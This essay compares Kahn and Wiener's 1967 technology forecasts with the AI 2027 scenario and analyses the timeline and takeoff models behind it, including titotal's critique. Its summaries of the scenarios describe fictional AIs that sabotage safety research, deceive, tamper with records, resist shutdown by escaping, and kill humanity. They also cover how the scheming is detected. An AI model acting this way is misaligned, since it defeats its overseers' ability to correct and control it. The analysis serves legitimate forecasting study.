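With Albright's hit rate, giving every innovation the same probability above 50 per cent scores worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50 per cent. With the lenient count, 90 per cent is still too confident but scores better than 50 per cent. Kahn and Wiener were therefore overconfident by either count, but did worse than a coin only under strict grading. Strict grading seems fairer, because they expected most of the innovations to arrive long before 2000.

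The calculation also assumes that Kahn and Wiener were equally sure of everything, which can't be quite right, since they presumably thought satellite television more likely than hibernation. If they had given 80 per cent to twenty computing items and 36 per cent to the other eighty, they would have scored about 0.22 even with Albright's hit rate. Nobody could have known those percentages in 1967, but the example shows that forecasters can improve their scores by separating stronger claims from weaker ones. Kahn and Wiener did this to some extent by separately listing the twenty-five less likely possibilities and ten radical ones that they did not expect by 2000, if ever. Albright's panel rated only the hundred, so we can't use its results to check whether the items they were surest of came true more often than the rest.

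### Compared with whom?

Muehlhauser's main reservation is that there is nothing to compare the 45 per cent with. No poll from 1967 is available in which other experts estimated how likely each of the hundred innovations was. With one, we could tell which items were obvious at the time and whether Kahn and Wiener knew more than their contemporaries.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked Americans' predictions about technology and its effects and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. Kahn and Wiener's hit rate therefore looks fairly ordinary for technological forecasts, though Wise's forecasters may have attempted easier or harder predictions.

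Muehlhauser later commissioned a broader study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which examined 769 forecasts from sixteen documents, including *The Year 2000* and Gordon and Helmer's 1964 long-range study at RAND. Mullins's team could verify only 435 of them, partly for lack of time and partly for lack of good information. The team allowed a margin of 30 per cent of the forecast period, so a forecast made in 1967 for the year 2000 would succeed if the event came between about 1990 and 2010. Forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion, which fits Albright's explanation, and every method did better than uninformed guessing. Because the study compared methods across all the documents together, its findings do not show whether Kahn and Wiener outperformed RAND's experts.

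### Iklé's essay

All of this could be understood at the time. Directly after Kahn and Wiener's article in Daedalus is "Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?", an essay by Fred Charles Iklé, another participant in Bell's group. Iklé begins by asking "How can we tell a good prediction from a bad one?" and warns that, without an answer, forecasters will not know whether they are making progress.

Iklé did not think counting hits was enough, because many trivial or useless predictions come true. He wanted to judge predictions by their purpose. Those meant to entertain may only need to be plausible. Others satisfy curiosity about where society is heading, and he called these Sunday predictions because nobody has to act on them on Sunday. A guiding prediction, as he called it, should help someone choose, so it has to describe the consequences of different courses of action. He complained that much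 writing about the future at the time was "nothing but collections of random predictions" that made no difference to what anyone would do. He did not name Kahn and Wiener, but readers who had just seen their five-page list of innovations might have thought of them.

Iklé considered one set of predictions better than another if following it leads to a future we like more. He recognized that this standard can be applied only in hindsight, and that even then we rarely know what would have happened otherwise. A man who buys a Ford car, for example, will never know how he would have fared with a Chrysler, although a man who buys Ford shares can later look up what Chrysler shares would have earned him. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* uses nearly the same standard, calling a forecast successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have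 without it.

The standard matters for the controversial items on the list. Iklé mentions that a prediction can defeat itself when people act on it. If a government read about a dangerous innovation and prevented it, Albright's panel would record a miss, even though the warning had worked as a guiding prediction should. There is no evidence that this happened with any of the hundred innovations, but a hit rate alone could not show whether it had.

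Iklé told the group that he felt rather alone in caring about method. Kahn agreed that people who recommend policies should check how they might be wrong, but he thought that people who only describe the future bear less responsibility for their errors. That helps explain why he could publish a hundred predictions he considered nearly certain without a plan for checking them.

### From the list to the scenarios

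Muehlhauser deliberately left the standard world and its variations out of his assessment. Kahn and Wiener never called even their surprise-free projection likely, so its failure to come true does not show that they were overconfident.

The list gives some reason to distrust the scenarios, since Kahn and Wiener compiled it for the same book and were about twice as confident as they should have been. If a story needs five independent innovations that each have a 45 per cent chance, the chance of getting all five is below 2 per cent. But the list tests their judgement of technology, and the variations are mostly about politics. The score also can't count important things they left off the list, which is a serious gap because the complaint about the scenarios is that they omitted surprises.

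Muehlhauser suggests a different test, which is to compare the scenarios with the real world of 2000. He would have been surprised if one of them had more or less matched it, and would have thought slightly better of the method. If all of them were radically different from it, one might doubt that the method is useful. He did not carry out this test, but the Soviet Union survives in the standard world and all eight variations, which suggests that the result would have been poor.

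A reader would need odds for each scenario to score the scenarios as one can score the list. Kahn and Wiener stated some of their beliefs as odds. They write that when they give a range for a quantity, they would bet on it at perhaps two to one, five to one or twenty to one. They also say they would bet small sums, at even odds, that the last third of the century would bring fewer big surprises than either of the first two, but they do not define a big surprise.

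## AI 2027: one story with two endings

Kahn and Wiener built a detailed picture of a single year, 2000, and then varied it. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is mostly about the order of events. It gives a dated account of AI development from mid-2025 to about 2030, splitting into two endings near the end of 2027.

### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and repeatedly asking "what would happen next". They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the following one, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, many times over, until they had a story they found plausible. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of AI policy experts and dozens of technical experts. Scott Alexander, a well-known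 blogger, rewrote the material to make it more readable.

AI 2027 says its authors were not trying to reach any particular ending. Kahn and Wiener define a scenario as leading to a situation its author already has in mind, so working forward without a chosen ending is a real change, and it ought to give the authors more chance of being surprised by where they end up. It does not guarantee surprise, because after the first draft they knew roughly where the story went, and they also judged whether the next draft was plausible.

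In a critical review for Inference Magazine, also titled *AI 2027*, the reviewer shares the scenario's expectation of fast progress in AI, but thinks the story reads more like a "backwards rationalisation" of how runaway AI progress could happen than like a middle-of-the-road forecast. The finished text cannot settle whether the reviewer is right. The abandoned drafts would be better evidence, because they would show whether the ending ever changed.

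### The story up to October 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American firm is in the lead. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI systems that can speed up AI research, and AI 2027 measures their effect with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that, with the help of AI, the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without it.

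| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, good at well-defined coding tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a better and much faster programmer than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, in hundreds of thousands of copies; most human researchers can no longer contribute | 10 |
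| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 |

AI 2027 covers several months per chapter until the end of 2026, then has a chapter for every month from January 2027. Small charts show the state of the world at each stage, and a panel for 2026 puts OpenBrain's revenue at 35 billion dollars and AI's share of American power capacity at 2.5 per cent. Figures like these are much easier to check than most of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations.

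AI 2027 says that its forecast up to 2026 relied heavily on extending straight lines on graphs, and that 2027 is much harder to predict because AI is by then changing the speed of its own development. The dates become more precise at this point because more happens in each month of the story, even though the forecast is less certain. A chapter heading such as "September 2027" doesn't show that AI 2027 also considers it plausible for progress that year to be up to five times slower or faster.

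In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and by the autumn DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs, though not proof, that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals other than those its developers tried to give it. When the team adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests that the unaltered system had been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception when it has no reason to.

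In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The government, under pressure, sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give up America's lead over China.

### One vote, two endings

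The story branches when the committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 then makes itself indispensable to the government and the armed forces. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems arrange a peace treaty that is really a bargain between the two of them, and in mid-2030 the AI they have jointly designed kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

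In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is less capable but reasons in English that people can read. The President makes rival American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. By January 2028 the researchers have a system with the right goals, and its successors negotiate a treaty with China's AI. By 2030 the world is rich and peaceful, and the United States largely controls it.

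The race ending of AI 2027 reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every kind of thinking, in December 2027. The slowdown ending reaches it only four months later, in April 2028. That ending is not entirely happy, because ten to twenty executives and officials control the most powerful AI in the world. AI 2027 leaves open whether they give their power back to democratic institutions or keep it for good.

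Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, by asking what would happen next. They also wanted to show a more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises, so they returned to the branch point and asked what would most likely lead to humans staying in control. They had therefore chosen part of the slowdown ending's outcome before writing it, which they had not done for the race ending.

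AI 2027 says that the race ending seemed the most plausible, but its explanation of the two endings doesn't give a percentage for either. This is surprising because the work gives so many other numbers. Someone who thinks the race ending has a 55 per cent chance and someone who thinks it has a 95 per cent chance could both call it the most plausible, and they would probably want very different policies. The presentation doesn't help the reader guess the probability. The vote is 6–4 in both endings, and the slowdown ending then has fifteen dated chapters while the race ending has five, so the ending judged less plausible is described in more detail.

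The authors recommend neither ending. *AI 2027* states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. The authors do think the committee should vote to slow down, but they disagree with many of the other choices people make in both endings.

### How much luck the slowdown ending needs

Sceptical readers object that the slowdown ending depends on far too much good fortune. After the vote, at least the following has to go right:

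- Agent-4, which runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, lets the company cut its copies off from one another.
- Researchers work out how to give an AI the right goals in about three months.
- China does not go to war as it falls behind.
- China's own AI, which is misaligned, settles for a share of the resources in space.
- The people who control OpenBrain's AI allow a mostly fair election in 2028.

*AI 2027* concedes most of this. It says that the ending rests on optimistic assumptions about how hard it is to align AI, and that it shows how humanity might muddle through with luck, "rude awakenings" and "virtuous people winning power struggles". It defends the ending by arguing that some leading AI companies, notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it, and it invites the companies to write up any better plan as a scenario of about ten pages.

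That is a fair challenge to the companies, and it makes the ending useful as a list of what a successful outcome might require. It also means nobody should treat the ending as a forecast in the same sense as the rest of the story.

Luck also matters before the vote. AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4 scheming. There would then be no memo, leak or vote, and events would presumably go much as they do in the race ending. Because the story branches at a committee meeting, the future seems to depend on one decision, but by the scenario's own account it may depend at least as much on whether anyone detects the scheming.

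The authors made their own recommendation later, in July 2026, when they proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe a verified agreement between the United States and China and a decade of cautious work on alignment. The delay in the scenario's slowdown ending is much shorter, at four months.

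### Two endings against eight variations

Kahn and Wiener's variations and the endings of *AI 2027* are both ways of admitting that the main story may be wrong, but their designs differ a good deal.

| | *The Year 2000* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A standard world and eight variations | Two endings |
| Where they part | At no particular event | At a vote in October 2027 |
| What varies | How far governments cooperate, and which bloc or power has momentum | Whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and whether its successors have the right goals |
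| What stays much the same | Population and output of the major powers | The timetable for AI, to within a few months, and the rivalry with China |
| What the authors thought likeliest | The standard world | The race ending |

The branch point in *AI 2027* improves on Kahn and Wiener's scenarios in one respect, because a reader can tell exactly who decides, when, and on what evidence. Kahn and Wiener valued branching points, but their eight variations mostly describe different worlds, and a reader can't easily tell which decision in 1975 or 1985 would lead to one rather than another. The two endings of *AI 2027* also differ enormously, since almost everyone dies in one of them.

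Two endings to one story, though, cover the main uncertainties less well than eight variations do. Both endings share the same events up to October 2027, and neither applies if AI progress stalls in 2026, if three companies are level with one another, or if AI systems turn out to be fairly easy to align. The authors say that they explored many other branches while writing, and they offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, but the prizes only invite other people to cover the missing cases.

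The two endings even share some of their more doubtful political assumptions. In the race ending, China offers great concessions for a pause, and the President turns them down because America is winning. In the slowdown ending, his AI adviser lists a deal among his options, but he chooses to try for outright victory. Inference Magazine calls this extremely unrealistic, arguing that great powers fear any upset to nuclear deterrence and would want to preserve the balance. Whether or not the reviewer is right, a set of scenarios should include at least one in which the President wants to preserve that balance from the beginning.

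Kahn and Wiener varied the politics but kept their projections of national output fixed, while AI 2027 varies a decision and its consequences but keeps its timetable for AI fixed. In both cases, the fixed part is the one with the most elaborate numbers. This is convenient, because the author has to do the calculations only once, but it leaves the reader with no alternative story if the calculations are wrong.

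### The most likely year and the middle year

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* to mean that the authors expected very powerful AI in that year. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the introduction to correct this. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their modal year for artificial general intelligence, the single year they thought most likely. Their median years, by which they gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, which the story places in March 2027, was 2030.

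The modal year and the median year of a forecast can easily differ. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 7 per cent chance of happening in 2026, 15 per cent in 2027, and 12, 10 and 8 per cent in the next three years. She spreads the remaining 48 per cent thinly over all later years and the possibility that it never happens. Her modal year is 2027, which has the highest probability. Her median year is 2030, when the running total reaches 52 per cent. Although 2027 is her most likely year, she sees a 78 per cent chance that the event will not have happened by the end of it.

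Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because a project can be decades late but can't be early by more than the time that remains. Asking only what would happen next makes the problem worse. Suppose the ferry town's bridge has to go through planning, fundraising and construction, and each stage has a 60 per cent chance of taking one year and a 40 per cent chance of taking three. A planner who picks the likelier outcome at each stage will write a story in which the bridge opens after three years. That is the most likely single story, but its probability is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. In the other 78 per cent of cases, at least one stage takes three years, so the bridge takes at least five.

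Inference Magazine quotes an *AI 2027* author as calling the scenario "a conservative position where the trends don't change, nobody does an insane thing". That is very close to Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free projection, although nothing suggests that he took it from them. *AI 2027* is far more dramatic than anything in their standard world, with espionage, an arms race and perhaps the end of humanity. But each step is the one that seemed natural after the last, so the scenario leaves out surprises much as Kahn and Wiener's baseline did.

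The same review is an example of this misreading. The reviewer writes that *AI 2027* "expects" the superhuman coder in March 2027, calls that aggressive, and suggests that it could come at any time from 2027 to 2035. Lifland's median of 2030 is well within that range, so the reviewer and at least one author were closer on this point than the review suggests.

AI 2027 is partly to blame. It puts the year in its title, describes the scenario as a best guess, and mentions its later median dates only in a footnote and a research supplement, where many readers probably missed them. It also mixes two kinds of estimate. The takeoff starts earlier than its median date, but it describes the speed of progress during 2027 as roughly a median guess. A careful reader would therefore move the whole story a few years later without stretching it out, which no one could work out from the title.

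### A second story, with rivals

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which deliberately changes two main premises of the first scenario. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 does not "go down without a fight" when people discover that it is misaligned. The second change takes up the first item on the list of lucky breaks above.

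Competition pushes the companies to release their systems early, and in the spring of 2027 a NeuroMorph system removes a safety check from hospital software, which kills four patients. Congress responds with a law that gives the government access to the leading models for testing. Competition also means that when the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the government can use a rival's system, Elara-3, to examine it. The tests are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. The President still decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. In *AI 2027*, where only one company is in front, no outside system is good enough to test Agent-4.

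In the first scenario, shutting down Agent-4 opened the way to the hopeful ending. Here the same decision, made in the same month, comes too late because Agent-4 expected trouble and has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. That copy has allied with DeepCent's AI, and in November it spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers its services to governments that fear American domination.

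The AI Futures Project calls the two changes the "independent variables" of the scenario, as if it were an experiment. The comparison is only partly apt, because the project also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and AI better at persuasion, so a reader can't be sure which change produces which result. The tests on Agent-4, for instance, need both a capable rival and a government that knows how to use it. Changing one premise at a time would have taken at least two more stories, but they could have been short.

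The project deliberately kept the timetable, although by then it was stressing that 2027 was not its median forecast. It argues that much the same events could take place in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on the speed of the takeoff than on when it begins. That is plausible for events inside the companies but harder to believe of the politics, since by 2035 there would be different leaders in Washington, perhaps a treaty, and eight more years of research on aligning systems like Agent-4.

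## The numerical models under AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published calculations for the timetable it kept in its second story. Most of them are in three of AI 2027's research supplements, which cover how much computing power AI companies will have, when AI will be able to do the work of their best programmers, and how fast it will improve after that.

### How much computing power

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) measures computing power in units of the H100, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2024. He starts from a world total equal to about 10 million H100s in March 2025. He expects chip efficiency to grow by a factor of 1.35 each year, in line with a past trend, and chip production by a factor of 1.65. At those rates, the total grows by a factor of about 2.25 each year, or roughly tenfold by December 2027.

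The factor of 1.65 depends partly on judgement. The main suppliers of chip packaging and fast memory were planning for growth of about 1.6 times a year. Dean thinks they will beat their plans and double capacity every year, but he then divides by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. The two adjustments almost cancel out, so his estimate is close to the suppliers' figures.

He also expects the leading company's share of the world total to rise from about 5 per cent to as much as 20 per cent, so its computing power grows about fortyfold by December 2027. He estimates that research experiments use 4 per cent of this power in 2024 and 35 per cent in late 2027, when another 6 per cent is enough to run 600,000 copies of an AI researcher.

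Dean describes the world total and the companies' shares as relatively independent of the scenario, but calls the later steps "far more conditional" on the rapid progress it depicts. In the story, the company uses a third of its computing power for experiments because AI systems do the research by then and have to wait for results. The figure of 600,000 copies is therefore not evidence that the story is likely, since Dean partly assumed the story to get it.

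### When AI can do the coding

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will first have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5 per cent of its computing power. The system doesn't have to be good at deciding which experiments are worth running.

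Their simpler method extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and checks how often AI systems complete the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. In early 2025 the horizon for 80 per cent success was 15 minutes. In AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the team admits that a straight line on METR's graph is where its forecast starts, but hopes that the rest is a little more sophisticated. The steps are:

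1. Choose a doubling time for the horizon. METR had found 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024, the latter from only a few systems. Lifland and Jurkovic choose 4.5 months.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's figure is about 1.5 months of work. Lifland's is 10 years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones, and his range runs from 1 month to 1,200 years.
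3. Choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gives a 45 per cent chance that the doubling time stays constant, 45 per cent that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, and 10 per cent that each takes 10 per cent more. Jurkovic's figures are 50, 40 and 10.
4. Add about 4 months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtract about 1 month because companies have better systems than the ones they release.
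5. Shorten the result, because AI will increasingly help with the research along the way.

For most of these inputs, the forecasters give a range that they are 80 per cent sure contains the true value. A program then draws values from the ranges thousands of times and records the date each set leads to.

Lifland puts more weight on the second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. A score of 1.5 is roughly what the best human could get in eight hours, and the best AI system in early 2025 scored about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reaches 1.5 in 2026. A system that does well on short, neatly scored tasks may still be useless for much of a company's work, so the forecasters list the abilities such a system would still lack. They then estimate how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to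 close each gap.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
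| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide, because adding medians doesn't give the median of the total, and the simulation then shortens the times to allow for AI's help. The decimal places don't reflect measurement. For the gap in the third row, Lifland guessed how many months an AI system would lose without automatic scoring, then multiplied that by two more guessed ranges, with help from OpenAI's o3-mini model. He kept the result, 0.8 to 45 months, because it seemed roughly right.

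Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed their own estimates. They expected AI to manage month-long tasks slightly sooner than Lifland or Jurkovic did, but almost everything else to take much longer. Excluding the first row, their gaps total 62 months, compared with Lifland's 24.5. One of their reasons was that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their score at least 25 times an hour, while human experts checked it about 3 times. Agents that rely so much on instant feedback may do badly at work without it.

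The next table gives each median year for the superhuman coder, with the 80 per cent range in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending time horizons | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Allowing for outside factors | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

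In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch attributes the extra year in its last estimate to the possibility that governments intervene, China invades Taiwan, or the leading companies stumble or don't make coding their first priority. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* worries about the method more generally, because people tend to discover new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. The "anything else" row is meant to cover such gaps, and FutureSearch's allowance there is nearly three times Lifland's.

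### A curve that reaches infinity

Most of the public argument has been about step 3, and in particular about doublings that keep getting shorter. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.65. The time needed for *n* doublings is

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never passes 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 becomes infinite in December 2028.

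Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 working months is ten doublings away from 15 minutes, and Lifland's threshold of 10 working years is a little over sixteen. Before any allowance for AI's help with research, they take this long:

| Each doubling takes | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent less time | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| the same time | 45 months | 73 months | never |
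| 10 per cent more time | 72 months | 168 months | never |

Lifland's threshold is a horizon about eighty times as long as Jurkovic's, but on the accelerating curve reaching it takes only eight more months. The rate at which the doubling time shrinks matters much more. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the last, instead of 10 per cent less, the system would need 51 months to reach Lifland's threshold.

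In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a long examination of the code. Titotal (2025) points out that *Timelines Forecast* described the curve in words but gave no equation for it. Titotal worked one out, used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030, and got a complex number, because the curve has no meaningful value after it reaches infinity. Even with a starting horizon of one nanosecond and a required horizon of a trillion years, the curve predicts a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

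A Reddit user had tried something similar with the full simulation, starting from 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved out to 2035. Both results make sense. From 15 nanoseconds, Jurkovic's threshold is about 46 doublings away. Reaching it takes just under 45 months on the accelerating curve, compared with 29 from the real starting point, but seventeen years with a constant doubling time. The forecast as a whole was therefore less absurd than the nanosecond example suggests, because only the accelerating curve depends so weakly on the starting point, and it made up somewhat less than half of the simulated futures.

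Still, a curve this odd needs good reasons. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that METR's trend had recently sped up, and that for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal doubted that the second point applies to AI, which learns from examples, because far more tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones.

A third argument supports the opposite of what the forecasters concluded. Companies used to wait months before releasing a finished model and now wait only weeks, which the forecasters took as a sign of acceleration. But if the older models were ready well before their release dates, they should be plotted earlier on the graph, and progress since then has been slower than it looks.

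### The fit to past data, and the authors' corrections

Titotal also compared the curves with METR's record. Once the model includes AI's help with research, the median accelerating curve does not match the past at all, and even the "constant" doubling time gets shorter. Titotal applied the formula for AI's help to past years and found that it implied research was about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated the benefit from AI at between 3 and 30 per cent.

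titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's eleven data points. The curves fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one reaches an infinite horizon and the other reaches a horizon of only a few months. This is a worse problem for the forecast than the nanosecond, because it uses the real data and shows that they can't determine which curve is right.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with the past. This is partly fair, because a forecast that a trend will change can't be judged only by how well it fits the old trend. But such a forecast needs other support, and for AI 2027 that support is mostly intuition about long tasks.

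Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that titotal had found several mistakes and offered a $500 bounty. He withdrew the argument about release dates and apologised for a graph that members of the team had shared as the scenario's prediction, although it had not come from the model. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15 per cent easier. If the first doubling took the same time, the curve would then reach infinity after 30 months instead of 45.

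Titotal had also noticed that the simulation did not use the S-shaped curve for RE-Bench and instead used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland conceded that the method might be better without RE-Bench. The curve requires a guess at the highest possible score, and he defended making that guess as better than fitting no curve.

Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The revision moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 for time horizons, and from December 2028 to March 2030 for benchmarks and gaps. The largest change made research harder as it goes on, so that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields the same amount of progress. He also made acceleration more likely at longer horizons, whereas previously the program had set this once at the start. He argued that anyone who lowers the starting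 horizon should also lower the chance of acceleration. That is a reasonable answer to the nanosecond test, but titotal found the new version even stranger, because if growth has not begun to accelerate, recent data can hardly be evidence that it will.

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in the part of the code that accounts for AI speeding up research. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder will make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway there, the speedup should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug made their median forecast about nine months too early. The intended formula never gives a speedup below 1 when run backwards in time, so it would not have produced titotal's strange result for 2022.

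### From coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimates how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. It holds computing power for training fixed, so all the progress comes from better software. For each step, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI, and then how much AI would speed them up.

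AI 2027 measures how much AI speeds up software research with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks a company would need without AI to make the progress it makes in one week with AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments, so it is much lower than the speed-up in coding alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast. They then list the gains this would bring to research, for example by letting a company give all its chips to one urgent project or catch bugs before they ruin an experiment. Multiplied together, these gains come to 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on a multiplier of 5.

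A better AI system raises the multiplier, and a higher multiplier brings the next system sooner. Suppose a step would take people *P* years, and the multiplier climbs from *a* to *b* during it by the same percentage for each unit of progress. The step then takes

*P* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*) years

For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate 4 human years and a multiplier that rises from 5 to 25. The step then takes 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) ÷ 1.61, or 0.4 years. If the multiplier stayed at 5, it would take 0.8 years, so the feedback halves the time.

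| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier | Time by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

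The first published figure is lower than the formula's because it includes a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. On these numbers, the company does 118 years of human research in about ten months. In the simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each step, the median date of superintelligence is April 2028.

The 19 years come from a short calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that ten years of research lead to an AI as good as the company's average researcher, and that five more would lead to one as good as its best. They define the next step as twice as large as the one from average to best, and assume that each doubling of total research brings an equal improvement. The total then has to grow from 15 years to 15 × 1.5², or about 34, which is 19 more. If going from average to best takes ten years of research instead of five, the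 next step requires 60 years of research and takes eleven months instead of under four.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also used intuition to choose between methods, as they more or less acknowledge. For the superhuman coder, they listed the separate gains and multiplied them, and they kept this method because they liked its answer. For the superhuman researcher, the same method gave a multiplier of 417, which they thought felt too high. They preferred two estimates of 26 and 24, which they built from small surveys of AI researchers. One of the survey results came from eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

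Sceptics have argued that if AI can't speed up some task that takes a tenth of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also choose better experiments, and so learn more from the same amount of work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander similarly argues that smarter researchers would use scarce chips more efficiently. The logic is sound, but it makes the multiplier depend on how far AI can surpass the best humans at choosing experiments, which nobody has been able to measure.

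A more technical dispute concerns how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the takeoff calculation, each doubling of total past research effort produces about four doublings in the value of an AI's research work. If that number stays above one, each improvement arrives sooner than the last, and if it falls below one, progress slows down. Tom Davidson, whose earlier takeoff model Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on, estimated it at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. Researchers at Epoch AI thought it was probably near or below 1. The story shows neither this disagreement nor Kokotajlo and Lifland's own uncertainty, although their 80 per cent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

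### The model of December 2025

On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both calculations with a single one, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). In this model, AI first automates coding, then the judgement used to choose experiments, and then improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The first milestone is now the "automated coder", a somewhat weaker standard than the superhuman coder.

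The new model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference comes from lower expectations of how far AI will speed up research before it can do all the coding. That part of the old model also contained the bug and had given titotal the implausible figure for 2022. The bug accounted for only nine months, so the forecasters must have changed their minds about much else. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to clear up misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

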